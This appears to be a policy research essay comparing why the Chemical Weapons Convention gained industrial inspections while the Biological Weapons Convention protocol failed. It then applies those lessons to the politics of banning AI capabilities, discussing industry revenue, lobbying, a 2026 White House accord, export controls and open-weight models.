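*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies to find out why governments manage to limit some and not others. It focuses on two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Warships have heavy guns and armor that cargo ships lack, but a fermenter can look the same whether it holds vaccine or anthrax. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others.

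When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, governments need inspectors to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, inspections risk exposing too many other secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no agreements in this "dead zone." They are more hopeful about technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike but are few. An inspector at a nuclear reactor, for example, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

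Vaynman and Volpe rate chemistry and modern biotechnology the same. In both fields, weapons work looks like civilian work, the weapons play only a minor role in the armed forces, and the civilian economy depends heavily on the technology. These ratings alone would suggest similar treaties, so to explain the different outcomes, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether military or civilian concerns weighed more in each negotiation. They predict a limited agreement with intrusive inspections where military concerns dominate, as in the CWC, and few agreements and no inspections where civilian concerns dominate, which fits the failure of the BWC protocol.

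Company secrets, rather than the two scores, therefore explain most of the difference in inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies could tolerate inspectors because domestic regulators already watched them closely and their mature technology held few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries and wanted to protect them.

The maturity of the technology is a more convincing explanation than domestic regulation. Makers of bulk chemicals could often license a competitor's process, while a biotechnology company might depend on one strain that nobody else had. Domestic regulation is a poor explanation because the US Food and Drug Administration already inspected drug plants, in ways that CSIS's industry experts found similar to the trial inspections they proposed.

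Vaynman and Volpe also write that the military saw few risks in chemical inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment found nearly the opposite, and American negotiators cut back the industry's 1991 proposal because they wanted to keep inspectors out of military sites.

The BWC is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that agreements in this field should be nearly impossible. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the United States had already given up biological weapons and thought the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. They suggest that no treaty might have been better than one the Soviet Union could violate undetected. This is a reasonable explanation of the 1972 agreement, but it depends on what governments believed about the weapons' usefulness rather than on the two features of the technology.

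### Tonnes of chemicals and vials of bacteria

A more useful technical difference is quantity. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, points out that monitoring stocks works poorly for living organisms, because someone can grow a large amount from a small seed stock. The CWC sets its thresholds by quantity, so inspectors can ignore 100 grams of missing thiodiglycol, but 100 grams of missing anthrax culture could start a weapons program.

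Accounting can still catch a large biological program, as UN inspectors showed when they audited Iraq's culture medium. But they were looking for tons of nutrients, and a smaller program would have left a smaller discrepancy in the records.

According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control, the United States calls a treaty verifiable only if it can detect a violation with high confidence before the violation becomes a significant military threat. This standard is much harder to meet for anthrax than for mustard agent, because a few kilograms of anthrax could be enough to pose such a threat. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American negotiator Donald Mahley as saying in 2001 that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons."

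But governments choose how much certainty to demand. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The US Senate also accepted some doubt about chemical weapons when it approved the CWC, which supporters admitted was not foolproof.

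Daley thinks the BWC protocol failed partly because of political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle. This fits the evidence better than a purely technical explanation, because European governments faced the same technical difficulties and still wanted random visits.

### Who pays for inspections and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained the politics of regulation by asking whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table takes the names of his four types from *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of a book Wilson edited, and the examples from *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980).

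| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social security |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Labor and management fighting over unfair labor practices |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rules that protect an industry from price competition |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety laws |

Weapons inspections look like entrepreneurial politics, since the inspected companies bear much of the cost while the public gets the safety benefit. Industry can lose such fights, as it did in the 1960s when Congress passed car safety and other consumer laws over the objections of well-organized business groups. Wilson thought supporters of such laws usually attack a clear villain and have little reason to compromise, because their moral appeal depends on not giving way.

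The CWC doesn't fit this description very well. Iraq's gas attacks and Libya's plant at Rabta made those countries villains, but negotiators compromised with chemical companies for years. One reason is that the companies also had something to gain. Ratification protected their exports to other members, wide coverage spread the burden of inspections to foreign competitors, and supporting a ban improved their image. Because both the benefits and the costs were concentrated, the talks came closer to interest group bargaining.

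Drug companies had little to gain from the BWC protocol. PhRMA didn't even want to take part in the technology-sharing provisions. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs were frightening, but they gave the public no reason to be angry with American drug companies. PhRMA also argued that patients would share the cost. *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, published by BWPP, a network of groups that monitor the treaty, quotes PhRMA's July 1998 warning that extra regulatory expenses would "ultimately affect the cost" of medicines. In Wilson's terms, PhRMA was presenting a cost to a few companies as a cost to everyone.

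The same industry took different positions on the two treaties, which is the best evidence that what companies expected to lose shaped their positions. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* records that PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization both supported the CWC, so they did not oppose international inspectors on principle. But the CWC exempted biological processes, so it put few of their most valuable secrets at risk, whereas the BWC protocol would have sent visitors to the plants where companies kept those secrets.

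### The value of one strain and one reputation

A 1999 bill in the US Congress, quoted in the joint paper by Klotz and colleagues, said that one bacterial strain could represent a large part of a company's investment and that losing it to arms control monitoring could cost billions of dollars. A rough calculation shows why companies and supporters of the protocol could disagree about the seriousness of this risk. If a strain is worth $1 billion and one visit in a thousand leads to its theft, the average loss is $1 million per visit, 20 times what Dixie Chemical expected to pay for a chemical inspection. But the protocol was expected to bring a random visit to each site only about once every 27 years, which makes the average loss about $37,000 a year.

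A large drug company could treat that as a business expense, but a small one might not survive the theft. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also invented, because nobody had measured the real risk. This uncertainty fits an objection to Wilson's theory that DeLong mentions. The legal scholar Peter Schuck argued that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs. Chemical companies could learn from trial inspections, but American drug companies had mainly the Russian visit to Pfizer to go on, which gave them reason to be pessimistic.

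Reputation may have led the two industries to take opposite positions on inspections. Winzoski argues that chemical companies supported a ban to repair an image damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals. Admitting inspectors could help such a company show that it had nothing to hide. A vaccine maker that the public already trusted had less to gain, and people might wonder why weapons inspectors were visiting its plants.

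Drug companies had scandals too. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed at least 107 Americans. But opening a plant to weapons inspectors would not have reassured anyone about drug safety. Reputation therefore helps explain why only the chemical industry looked for a weapons treaty to support. It explains less about the details of the inspection rules, because a company could have improved its image by endorsing a ban without spending years on sampling and record audits.

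None of this shows that companies decided the outcome. Wilson thought it too simple to say that regulated industries determine what regulators do. The US government overrode PhRMA on clarification visits in 1998, and its reasons for rejecting the protocol in 2001 went well beyond PhRMA's complaints.

### Which government secrets inspectors would have seen

The United States had different kinds of military secrets to protect under the two treaties. NTI's *United States Chemical Overview* dates the American chemical weapons program from near the end of World War I to the early 1990s. By the time OPCW inspectors arrived in 1997, the government had stopped making chemical weapons and was destroying its stocks. Much of what it still wanted to hide, such as the composite materials in stealth aircraft, had nothing to do with poison gas. A company could cover those materials and still let an inspector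 check for nerve agents.

Managed access is much less useful when the secret is what the inspectors came to ask about. American officials could have covered the germ bomb they had secretly built, but then visitors could not have judged whether it was for defensive research. Showing it would have revealed the project and started an argument about whether the BWC allowed it. This is probably the strongest reason to think government secrecy mattered more in the biological case.

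These secrets are hard to separate from those of companies, because a company working on a government biodefense contract might keep both in the same laboratory notebook. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) reported that the government thought the protocol could weaken defenses that both government and industry researchers were developing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that inspections could expose both commercial secrets and biodefense data.

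But having a biodefense program doesn't always lead a government to reject inspections. Britain had biodefense laboratories at Porton Down and was still one of the strongest supporters of random visits. The George W. Bush administration was also unusually skeptical of international agreements. In its first year it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But Mahley said he had raised the same objections to the BWC protocol under President Clinton, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation.

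Soviet secrecy was an even earlier obstacle to inspections. According to research cited by Vaynman and Volpe, negotiators deliberately left verification out of the BWC because the Soviet Union would have rejected on-site inspections as too intrusive. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections for the CWC, which let negotiators turn to the details of inspecting civilian industry. If governments had negotiated the BWC fifteen years later, it might have had inspectors from the start.

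### Whether bans are easier before industries invest

It seems easier for governments to ban something before companies have invested in it, because there are no factories to close, no investors to compensate and no trade association to oppose the ban. The history of the BWC appears to support this.

The BWC opened for signature in 1972. Scientists developed a practical method for combining DNA from different organisms in 1973, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent a microbe they had engineered. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug, a diabetes treatment, in 1982, and had approved more than 125 such drugs by 2000. The attempt to add inspections to the treaty failed in 2001.

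But the adoption of the 1972 agreement and the failure of the 2001 protocol don't show that the industry's growth was to blame, because the agreement banned the weapons and the protocol would have introduced inspections of laboratories and factories. Governments did not agree on inspections in 1972 either, before commercial genetic engineering existed. Britain, which had proposed the treaty in 1968, thought at the time that verification was not technically possible. Drug companies already existed and had been mass-producing penicillin since the 1940s, but they had fewer secrets of the kind that later worried PhRMA.

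The CWC is a clearer counterexample. By the time governments signed it in 1993, the modern chemical industry was more than a century old, and almost every part of the economy used its products. Governments had also invested heavily in chemical weapons, and CWC members eventually declared and destroyed more than 72,000 tons of them. The treaty still banned the weapons and opened thousands of commercial plants to possible inspection.

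The industry's history also contradicts the simple version of the claim. American chemical companies helped keep the Senate from approving the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but in the 1980s, when they were far larger, they supported a much stricter treaty. Between 1960 and 1989 alone, the value of the industry's output grew more than tenfold, before adjusting for inflation.

### The size of an industry and its stake in a ban

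An industry can have large total sales but only a small stake in a banned item, meaning that a fully effective ban would eliminate little of those sales. The chemical industry was huge in 1989, but the government's latest nerve gas project was worth only about 0.04 percent of the industry's output. American drug companies had essentially no stake in biological weapons after the United States gave them up in 1969.

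That explains why neither industry fought hard to keep the weapons legal in the later negotiations. But some of the companies that lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s had been heavily involved in making gas during World War I, so they probably had more to lose than the average chemical company.

Enforcing a ban can also cost companies money. Even by the highest estimate, routine CWC inspections at American sites would have cost $20 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the chemical industry's annual shipments. Drug companies also expected few inspections, but inspectors might have found trade secrets, and a single theft could have been very expensive.

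This suggests a narrower version of the timing claim. An early ban is easier if companies would otherwise come to depend on selling the banned item. Early inspections may be easier if the industry's plants will soon hold many valuable trade secrets. But inspections can also become easier later, as competitors learn the aging processes and companies learn how to handle inspectors.

It may also matter whether inspections are agreed together with a ban or added later. The CWC combined a ban, inspections and trade penalties in one treaty, so a government that disliked the inspections could avoid them only by staying out of the treaty. In 1997, staying out would have left the United States outside a ban it supported and put its chemical exports at risk. The BWC protocol was separate from the ban, so in 2001 the United States could reject it and remain a full member of the BWC.

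According to Gustavsson, Wilson thought that adopting a major new policy required a change in public opinion, often after a crisis, but that people soon took the policy for granted. Arguments about amending it then depended more on who would gain and who would lose. The BWC protocol fits this pattern, because almost everyone already accepted the ban and the dispute was over what burdens the visits would impose and what they would achieve.

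Agreeing on the ban first may therefore have made inspections harder to obtain later. In 2022, BWC members put verification on the agenda of their new working group, the first time in 20 years that they had explicitly done so (UNIDIR, 2024). But if negotiators had insisted on inspections in 1972, the Soviet Union would probably have refused, and there might have been no treaty.

### The evidence compared

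| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work looks like civilian work, and the technology is widespread | Both treaties needed inspectors inside plants, where companies kept secrets | Chemistry and biotechnology get the same scores from Vaynman and Volpe, but only chemical plants got inspections |
| Small quantities matter more in biology | CWC rules count tonnes, but microbes multiply | UN inspectors found evidence in Iraq by auditing culture medium |
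| Companies faced different costs and benefits | PhRMA supported the CWC but opposed visits under the BWC protocol | The US government overrode PhRMA in 1998 and went beyond its objections in 2001 |
| Chemical companies had a reputation to repair | They turned against chemical weapons as scandals mounted | Endorsing a ban would have helped their image without years of work on inspections |
| The United States wanted to protect biodefense secrets | Officials gave this as a significant reason for rejecting the protocol | Britain had biodefense secrets too and wanted random visits |
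| Governments acted before the industry invested | The BWC ban came before commercial genetic engineering | The 1972 treaty had no inspections, and the CWC succeeded with an old and very large industry |

### What two cases can establish

The CWC introduced inspections when the chemical industry was already large and mature, while the BWC was agreed before the biotechnology industry grew and has no inspections. These two cases are enough to disprove the claims that a large, mature industry always prevents inspections and that acting before an industry grows guarantees them.

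Two cases can't show how much each cause contributed, especially when the causes push in the same direction. In 2001, trade secrets, biodefense secrets and a strict definition of verification all gave American officials reasons to reject the protocol. They might still have rejected it if any one of these reasons had been absent. Wilson likewise thought it unhelpful to look for a single explanation of regulatory politics.

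The European Union was prepared to accept the protocol, even though its members had large drug companies and one of them, Britain, also had a biodefense program. So neither large drug companies nor a biodefense program was enough on its own to make a government refuse. The United States probably refused because it had both and also took a stricter view of what verification had to achieve, though a comparison of a few allied governments can't prove this.

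The two treaties are also not independent cases, because diplomats designing the BWC protocol borrowed ideas from the CWC, and American officials could watch the OPCW's early disputes over access while deciding what to accept for biology. Without the CWC, the biological talks might have gone differently.

Chemical companies earned almost nothing from nerve gas by the 1980s, and drug companies earned nothing from biological weapons. The largest gap in the evidence is that neither case shows whether governments could ban a product that provided much of a large industry's revenue.

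## How a large AI industry changes the politics of banning AI capabilities

Chemical companies could give up nerve gas and lose almost nothing, but an AI company may be unable to give up a dangerous capability separately from the ones it sells. The same general abilities that make a model useful to a software firm can make it useful to a hacker. How hard AI companies would fight a ban therefore depends on whether it covers one thing their models do or the models themselves.

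### Narrow and broad bans

A capability prohibition forbids anyone to build or deploy AI systems that can do a specified thing. The prohibited capability can be narrow. Since December 2, 2026, for example, the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The makers of these apps could lose their whole business, but they are small and have few political allies. A large developer such as Google loses almost nothing, since it can block such requests and keep selling its other products.

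The ban covered a product that hardly anyone would defend, and it came in an amendment that otherwise helped the industry. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment also postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties affect far more companies than the ban does.

A broad ban might limit autonomous AI research, in which AI systems improve other AI systems with little human direction. Or it might forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The weapons conventions avoided this breadth by banning chemicals and germs according to their purpose, so a company could still make ink with thiodiglycol, which can also be used to make mustard agent. A purpose test would not help much with superintelligence, because the main fear is that people could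 lose control of it even if its owner only wanted to cure diseases. The law would have to forbid the system itself, as if the CWC had banned thiodiglycol even for making ink.

The table gives a rough idea of who would lose from five possible bans.

| What the ban covers | What large AI companies would lose | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification apps | Almost nothing | Small app makers |
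| Fully autonomous weapons | Some military contracts | Defense contractors |
| Autonomous AI research | A faster way to improve their models | The leading developers |
| Systems more capable than today's | Future products, but not current ones | The leading developers, their suppliers and their investors |
| Systems as capable as today's | Most of their AI revenue | Every developer and its customers |

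### How much an AI company has at stake

The AI industry still has less revenue than the chemical industry did when it turned against nerve gas. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. The chemical industry was worth $295 billion in 1989, unadjusted for inflation. But the government's nerve gas project was worth only about 0.04 percent of that, while a broad AI ban could affect nearly everything an AI company sells.

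Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest company to measure because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A ban that threatened 0.04 percent of its sales would cost it about $6.8 million a quarter, while a ban on systems as capable as today's could cost it most of the $17 billion.

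The cost to Anthropic of a limit set just above today's models is harder to estimate, because the company could go on selling the ones it has. But it has based its plans on growth. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic might not have to pay the full commitment. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments run to 2045. If Anthropic paid the full amount in equal installments until then, the payments would be about $47 billion a year, or roughly 70 percent of its current annual revenue. They could be higher in the early years because only some of them run that late. Anthropic might have trouble making these payments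 if a ban stopped its sales from growing.

A ban on better models could also push prices down. Anthropic said that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If companies couldn't release better models, they would have to compete even more on price.

Limiting autonomous AI research would not remove any current product, but it might do the most damage to Anthropic's plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that its core business plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. No chemical company ever told investors that its future depended on nerve gas. However, a prospectus is written to sell shares, so Anthropic's may exaggerate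 how much growth this research will bring.

Investors also have a stake. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called Anthropic's November 2026 offering, at $83 a share, the largest public offering in history. Campaign Legal Center reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth close to $1 trillion. That is about 15 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, a price that makes sense only if investors expect much higher sales. A credible ban on future models could therefore cost shareholders a great deal even before the company lost any customers.

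Anthropic's suppliers expect to receive the money it has promised to spend. Daley points out that AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would all have to help carry out an agreement limiting AI, and that each has different secrets and incentives. If an agreement barred a laboratory from training larger models, the laboratory would at least save the cost of training them, while the company that sells chips for that training would lose the sale.

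### What AI companies spend on lobbying and elections

AI companies have been lobbying more as their revenue has grown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years.

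Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise in AI lobbying to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Companies like Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying.

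OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them on lobbying in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). That was less than 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue alone. If Congress seriously considered a broad ban, the companies could afford to spend many times as much.

They and their investors have put far more into elections. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in donations ahead of the November 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that can hide their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to limit such spending, compares the AI donors to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. The comparison leaves out how much the AI donors disagree with one another.

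The larger of two rival networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

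The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

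*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Its figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how candidates backed by AI money alone did. But voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the same election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

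The industry may have done better than that suggests. Most candidates the super PACs supported were in safe seats, where donations don't change the result but may win the gratitude of a future committee chairman. The campaign was also mainly about state laws and safeguards. It showed that companies will pay to influence AI rules and that rivals will pay to oppose each other, but a ban on their most capable models might unite them.

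The voters' anger could matter more than the donations. Opposition to data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Probably few of them were thinking about superintelligence, but Love Canal damaged the chemical industry's reputation even though it had nothing to do with weapons. Chemical companies could repair that reputation partly by giving up a tiny line of business. AI companies have no similarly small concession to offer people who object to the data centers that run their products.

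### The accord of September 2026

The White House has so far preferred agreements with AI companies to laws. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

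The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

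The accord does not limit what a model can do. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are also hiring their own auditors, whereas OPCW inspectors are not hired by the companies they inspect.

The accord could still bind the companies more than they intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Some DNA suppliers screened voluntarily and later asked Congress for a law, but screening adds only a small cost to a product they can keep selling. Their example suggests that AI companies might accept compulsory audits, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a limit on the models.

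### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

The government can also act without the companies' agreement. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system, although an executive order that month had expressly disclaimed one.

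Officials used powers they already had to take a leading company's best products off the market, without waiting for Congress or a treaty. This is the best evidence that governments can still restrict AI companies despite their wealth.

But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days and left Anthropic's older models on sale. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter, which included almost all of those days. The company had good reason to cooperate and wait. If the government had tried to ban the models permanently, Anthropic would have had much more reason to go to court, and its customers and investors more reason to complain.

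The episode also shows how a government can restrict a capability without deciding that nobody should have it. The United States wanted to control who got the models and when, whereas a ban on the capability would also stop American agencies from using it. Governments accepted that kind of restriction on themselves when they joined the CWC, but the United States had already decided that it could do without chemical weapons, and it hasn't made a similar decision about advanced AI.

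### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the government over how the armed forces could use its models. It refused to allow every lawful use, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026).

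The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's dispute with the government resembles one in 1990, when Occidental and Mobay refused to sell the Army a nerve gas ingredient. In both cases, companies told the government that they didn't want to be involved in a kind of weapon, and officials threatened or punished them. But the chemical companies had much less to lose by refusing. They gave up one small order, and a fight in court might have improved their image. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers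 may delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

The chemical companies also had more power to stop the program, because the Army had no other American supplier. Anthropic has several large competitors, and if one accepts the government's terms, the armed forces can get a comparable model. Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced public opinion, but it could not keep AI out of autonomous weapons.

An AI company that already refuses a particular kind of military work would gain from a law that stopped its competitors from taking that work, and it would lose no business it hadn't already given up. Bans on particular military uses therefore seem more likely than broad bans to find support within the industry, at least from companies that refuse such work now. Companies that accept the work could lose contracts under a ban.

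Anthropic's refusal also did not limit its models' abilities. A model that is good at analyzing satellite images for a relief agency could probably help choose targets too, and Anthropic wants to keep selling that model for other purposes. A company can therefore be serious about refusing a use and still oppose a ban on the capability that makes the use possible.

### Whether investment has made a broad ban impossible

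In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues urge governments to restrict autonomous weapons soon, before armed forces depend on them too heavily to give them up. They studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that governments created 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

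One recommended model for an AI ban is the treaty on cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs. In 2007 a group of countries left a forum where any government could block an agreement, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. A similar absence would seriously weaken an AI ban, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

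Tefera and colleagues write about military dependence, but their argument also applies to commercial investment. Each new data center gives its owners, lenders and suppliers another reason to oppose a broad ban. The CWC isn't a counterexample, because the chemical industry didn't depend on nerve gas.

Commercial pressure seems to have weakened Anthropic's safety policy. The company used to promise to pause development if its models were about to become dangerously capable and it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company no longer felt that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead.

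The company's prospectus still warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Evidently a company can believe this and still conclude that stopping alone would only send its customers to competitors.

Kaplan's explanation also supports the more hopeful view, because a rule that bound everyone would remove his objection. Sofi cites an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which concluded that Anthropic should, by the company's own logic, be pushing harder for regulation. Mowshowitz read the prospectus similarly. He wrote that Anthropic would put outside evaluators in its offices on its own, but would carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry did.

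A shared limit could even raise companies' profits. Suppose two companies each earn $60 billion a year and spend $40 billion of it developing new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If one company stops development alone, it saves $40 billion but soon loses its customers. If a law makes both stop, each can keep its customers and the $40 billion.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that customers would keep paying the same prices for models that never improved. Prices might fall, especially if the two companies competed by cutting them. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would lose money even if profits rose for a while. The company that expected to win the race would also have less reason to accept a tie.

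A ban on AI capabilities would also have few large companies to bind. The CWC affected thousands of chemical plants, but the heads of six AI companies can meet in one room at the White House. That makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but each company has more to lose and more money to spend on resisting. The large chemical manufacturers helped the CWC pass partly because they wanted it. If they had opposed it, their small number would not have made it much easier to pass.

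The scandals over napalm and Agent Orange helped turn chemical companies against weapons work, but the damage only had to outweigh the value of a tiny line of business. An AI company would have to weigh the damage from a disaster against the value of its whole business, so a scandal of that size would not change its mind, though a larger one might.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If a large disaster convinced investors that the next model could bankrupt its maker, they might start to want a limit on AI capabilities themselves. Even then, governments might ban only the capability involved in the disaster. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, companies would probably offer tighter controls on hacking long before they offered to stop building more capable models.

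Current evidence suggests that narrow bans are achievable, and the largest companies might welcome some of them. A broad ban would probably require either a government willing to override the industry's objections or a shock much worse than any that chemical companies experienced. The June withdrawal shows that the American government has some of the power needed to impose a ban, but it has not yet shown that it wants to use this power for a lasting one.

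### Chinese companies and open-weight models

An agreement among American companies would leave out some important developers. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best American models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it.

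The chemical industry was much better placed than the AI industry is to make worldwide commitments. The companies represented at the 1989 Canberra conference had nearly all of the world's chemical production capacity, while all six signatories of the White House accord are American. No American trade association can make commitments for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, or for the thousands of people who download those models.

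American companies can therefore argue that a ban in the United States would mainly help China. This argument serves their interests, but it has some merit. If American developers had to stop at today's level of capability, Chinese developers could catch up within months and then offer better models to the same customers. Chemical companies also worried about foreign competitors, but they could respond by asking for wider inspections, partly because nobody was asking them to give up anything they wanted to sell.

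China might accept a limit more readily than the United States. Daley considers a weaker measure than a ban, an agreement under which the two countries would warn each other about large training runs. He thinks a country that expected to fall behind might welcome it, while one that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to join. The same reasoning applies to a ban, which would take away American companies' lead but deprive Chinese companies mainly of the chance to overtake them.

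Who would support a limit on AI capabilities depends on where it is set. If it allowed American companies to keep their best models but stopped Chinese companies from matching them, American companies might support it as protection from competitors, and the Chinese government would probably refuse. Each government also has military and intelligence agencies that want advanced AI, so its position may differ from that of its companies.

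Open-weight models make timing more important. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models because Anthropic controlled access to them. It could not have done this with an open-weight model, because people all over the world would already have had copies. Daley makes a related point about monitoring. If governments detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. A ban would have to stop an open-weight model before its developer published it, and if the developer was Chinese, that would be up to the Chinese government.

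## What reporting and inspection would ask of AI companies

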